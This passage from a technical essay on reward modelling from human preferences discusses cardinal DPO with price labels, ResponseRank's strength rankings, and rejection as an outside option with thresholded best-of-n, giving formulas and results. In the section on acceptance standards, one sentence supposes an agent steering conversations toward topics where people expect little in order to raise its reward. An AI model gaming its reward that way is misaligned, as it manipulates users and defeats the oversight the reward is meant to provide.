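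The theorem assumes that raters never make mistakes. If they do, the Bradley–Terry model can estimate how much better one answer is than another from how often raters choose it. Whitfill and Slocum respond that this frequency doesn't measure how much better the answer is. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, just as they prefer one without a dangerous medical error, but avoiding the medical error is worth far more.

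Their alternative is to ask how much people would pay, from a fixed budget, to replace one answer with another. If w is the price for replacing y with y′, the reward model minimizes

[r(x,y′) − r(x,y) − w]².

With enough data, and if money measures value in the same way throughout, prices determine the size of each difference between answers to the same prompt on a common scale. They leave each prompt's offset undetermined because it cancels when one answer's value is subtracted from another's. A developer can therefore use prices to guide trade-offs between prompts, but not to decide which answers to keep from a pool that mixes prompts.

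Whitfill and Slocum had five labelers state prices for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. Stating a price took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing a response. Their method, cardinal DPO (CDPO), replaces the DPO loss with the squared error between the price and the difference in implicit rewards.

Their first experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could judge each model as a whole. CDPO's choice of model matched the person's preference in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, and DPO's in 83.3 percent. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO matched the person's preference 91.7 percent of the time and DPO 33.3 percent. This is the most direct test of the theory, although it adjusted only one number, the weight on each model.

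In a second experiment, an existing reward model supplied the size of each difference, and CDPO's average reward was 50 percent higher than DPO's. These labels lacked the noise of human prices, and the same reward model scored the results. The third experiment used the human prices to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

| Measure (%) | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the preferred response | 51.1 | 51.6 |
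| Same, weighted by price | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Same, weighted by importance as a language model judged it | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Same, substantive differences only | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Same, differences in style only | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8 | 5.9 |

CDPO was correct about as often as DPO, but did better on the differences that mattered more and worse on style, as the theory predicts. The gains are small, and several figures are close to what guessing would produce.

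The main weakness is that the payments were hypothetical, so naming a high price cost people nothing. The researchers also divided each labeler's prices by how much those prices varied. This prevents people who name large sums from dominating, but it also removes real differences in how much people care.

### Ranking preferences by strength

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, needs only an indication of which preferences are stronger, not prices. For example, a preference may be stronger when four people agree on a comparison than when they split three to one, or when a person chooses faster. The method sorts comparisons into groups within which this signal is trustworthy, such as the choices of one annotator, and ranks the comparisons in each group by strength.

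Let d₁, …, dₖ be the leads in score of the preferred responses, from the strongest preference to the weakest. The model gives this ranking the probability

Πⱼ exp dⱼ / (1 + exp dⱼ + exp dⱼ₊₁ + … + exp dₖ).

Each factor is the chance that the next comparison in the ranking is the strongest of those left. The 1 represents an artificial comparison with a lead of zero. Ranking it last pushes the leads of all the real comparisons above zero. With only one real comparison, the formula becomes σ(d₁), the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

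The artificial comparison is a reference only for differences, not for the prompts' levels. Each lead is between two answers to the same prompt, so the prompt's offset still cancels. Learning that people prefer "Yes" for 7 more strongly than they prefer "No" for 8 helps determine how large the two leads are, but not how the correct answers compare with each other. Ranking the two comparisons adds no edge between their parts of the comparison graph.

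How well the method works depends heavily on the quality of the signal. Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on MultiPref, which has 5,323 prompts and four annotations for each comparison. Using agreement between annotators as the signal raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over ordinary training, and matched ordinary training's accuracy with about 30 percent fewer pairs. Using annotators' reports of whether their preference was slight or clear raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response times didn't help, perhaps because annotators also had to explain their choices and fill in other details.

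### An option to reject every answer

Raters could also say that none of the answers is good enough. The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset included a label for this, but examples with that label were left out of training. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) instead treats rejection as an *outside option* that competes with the responses.

Suppose a rater sees several responses to x. Let s(x,y) be the score of response y, and C(x) the score of rejecting them all. The rater adds independent random noise to each score and chooses the highest. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which also leads to the Bradley–Terry model, then

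P(choose yᵢ) = exp s(x,yᵢ) / [exp C(x) + Σⱼ exp s(x,yⱼ)],

P(reject all) = exp C(x) / [exp C(x) + Σⱼ exp s(x,yⱼ)].

Dividing the first by the second removes the denominator. Taking logarithms gives

R(x,yᵢ) = s(x,yᵢ) − C(x) = log [P(choose yᵢ) / P(reject all)].

R is the log-odds of a rater choosing the response over rejecting every response (the outside option). It is positive when choosing the response is more likely than rejecting them all, and negative when it is less likely. Both probabilities are observable, so R is identifiable for each response. The reward model learns R directly by maximizing the probability of the raters' choices, with the outside option fixed at zero.

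In the table of prime numbers, the answers to "Is 8 prime?" score 1 for "Yes" and 3 for "No". If the option to reject both answers also scores 1, then R is 0 for "Yes" and 2 for "No", and raters reject both answers 11 percent of the time. Adding 5 to both values of R would leave the comparison between the answers unchanged but lower the predicted rejection rate to less than 0.1 percent, which would not match the data.

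The level now depends on how often people reject responses, so the way a developer prepares the data can change it. Rho and Lee warn against balancing a dataset by removing some of the rejections. Discarding half of them at random would raise every R by log 2, or 0.69, and make some unacceptable responses appear acceptable.

The formula also assumes that the noise is independent for each response. Suppose raters accept a response half the time, so R is 0. If they see two identical copies, they should still reject both half the time and choose each copy a quarter of the time. The log-odds for each copy would then be log(0.25/0.5) = −0.69, even though the response is no worse. Responses from one language model are often similar, so this could be a problem in practice. Rho and Lee accept the assumption as an approximation and note that handling related alternatives would need a more complicated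 model.

### Best-of-n with a threshold

A system can use R to decide when to stop generating answers or whether to give none. Ordinary best-of-n selection generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score, however bad it is. Rho and Lee tested an alternative in a simulation. They had a small language model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, continue the openings of negative film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true scores, from −1 to 1. The simulated rater could also reject both continuations, and this option had a score of 0.

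A false acceptance is a selected response with a positive predicted score but a negative true one. False acceptances rose from 104 with one response to 210 with the best of 32, even though the average true score improved. On a difficult prompt, nearly all the responses are bad, and generating more of them makes it more likely that the reward model will overrate one.

Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold as the number of responses grows. Let F(t) be the share of responses to difficult prompts that score below t. They choose the threshold τ for n responses so that

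F(τ)ⁿ = F(0).

If 90 percent of these responses score below zero, for example, a single response passes 10 percent of the time. With 16 responses, the threshold rises to about the 99.3rd percentile, so that the best of them also passes only 10 percent of the time. The system generates a batch of responses, returns the best if it passes, and otherwise generates another batch. If no response passes, it can decline to answer.

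The table compares ordinary best-of-32 with two batches of 16, using either the higher threshold or a threshold of zero.

| Method | False acceptances | Acceptable responses rejected | Share of accepted responses that were acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 | 210 | 74 | 88.0% |
| Two batches, higher threshold | 63 | 548 | 94.3% |
| Two batches, threshold of zero | 225 | 73 | 87.0% |

The higher threshold reduced false acceptances by 70 percent, but it also rejected about a third of the acceptable responses. With a threshold of zero there was no such reduction, though the average time fell from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds because the system could stop after the first batch.

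These results don't measure how much the outside option contributes. All three methods used the same reward model, so the reduction in false acceptances came from raising the threshold. A comparison with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model whose threshold is tuned on a few labeled examples would show whether collecting rejections is worthwhile.

### Whether acceptable means the same for every prompt

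The simulation also gave the outside option the same score for every prompt, but people's standards vary. Rho and Lee expect a higher standard for factual questions than for creative ones, so they let C(x) depend on the prompt. A positive R then means a response is acceptable for its prompt, and R can't be used to compare the quality of responses to different prompts.

Suppose people accept a poem at a quality of 1 but medical advice only at 4. A poem with a quality of 3 has R = 2, and advice with a quality of 5 has R = 1. Both are acceptable, so a system that only has to decide whether to answer would correctly give both. But a developer who kept the responses with the highest R would choose the poem over the better advice. An agent that could influence its prompts might also get a higher R by steering conversations towards topics where people expect little.

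More choices of the same kind wouldn't reveal the standards, because adding the same constant to C(x) and to the quality of every response to x leaves R unchanged. In the comparison graph, rejecting the answers to one prompt and rejecting the answers to another are separate nodes, and giving both a score of zero connects them only by assumption. Asking raters whether the poem or the medical advice is better would test that assumption.

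The examples in which people reject everything may matter more than the fixed zero. In *ZeroPoint* (November 2026), most of the benefit for abstaining came from training examples with no fitting option, and a learned rejection class recovered most of that benefit. This is plausible because, with an outside option, only the difference s(x,y) − C(x) affects the choices. A flexible network can learn a separate score for rejection or the difference directly. It can't learn either without rejections in the data, because raising the scores of all the responses would then keep lowering the loss, however bad the responses were.
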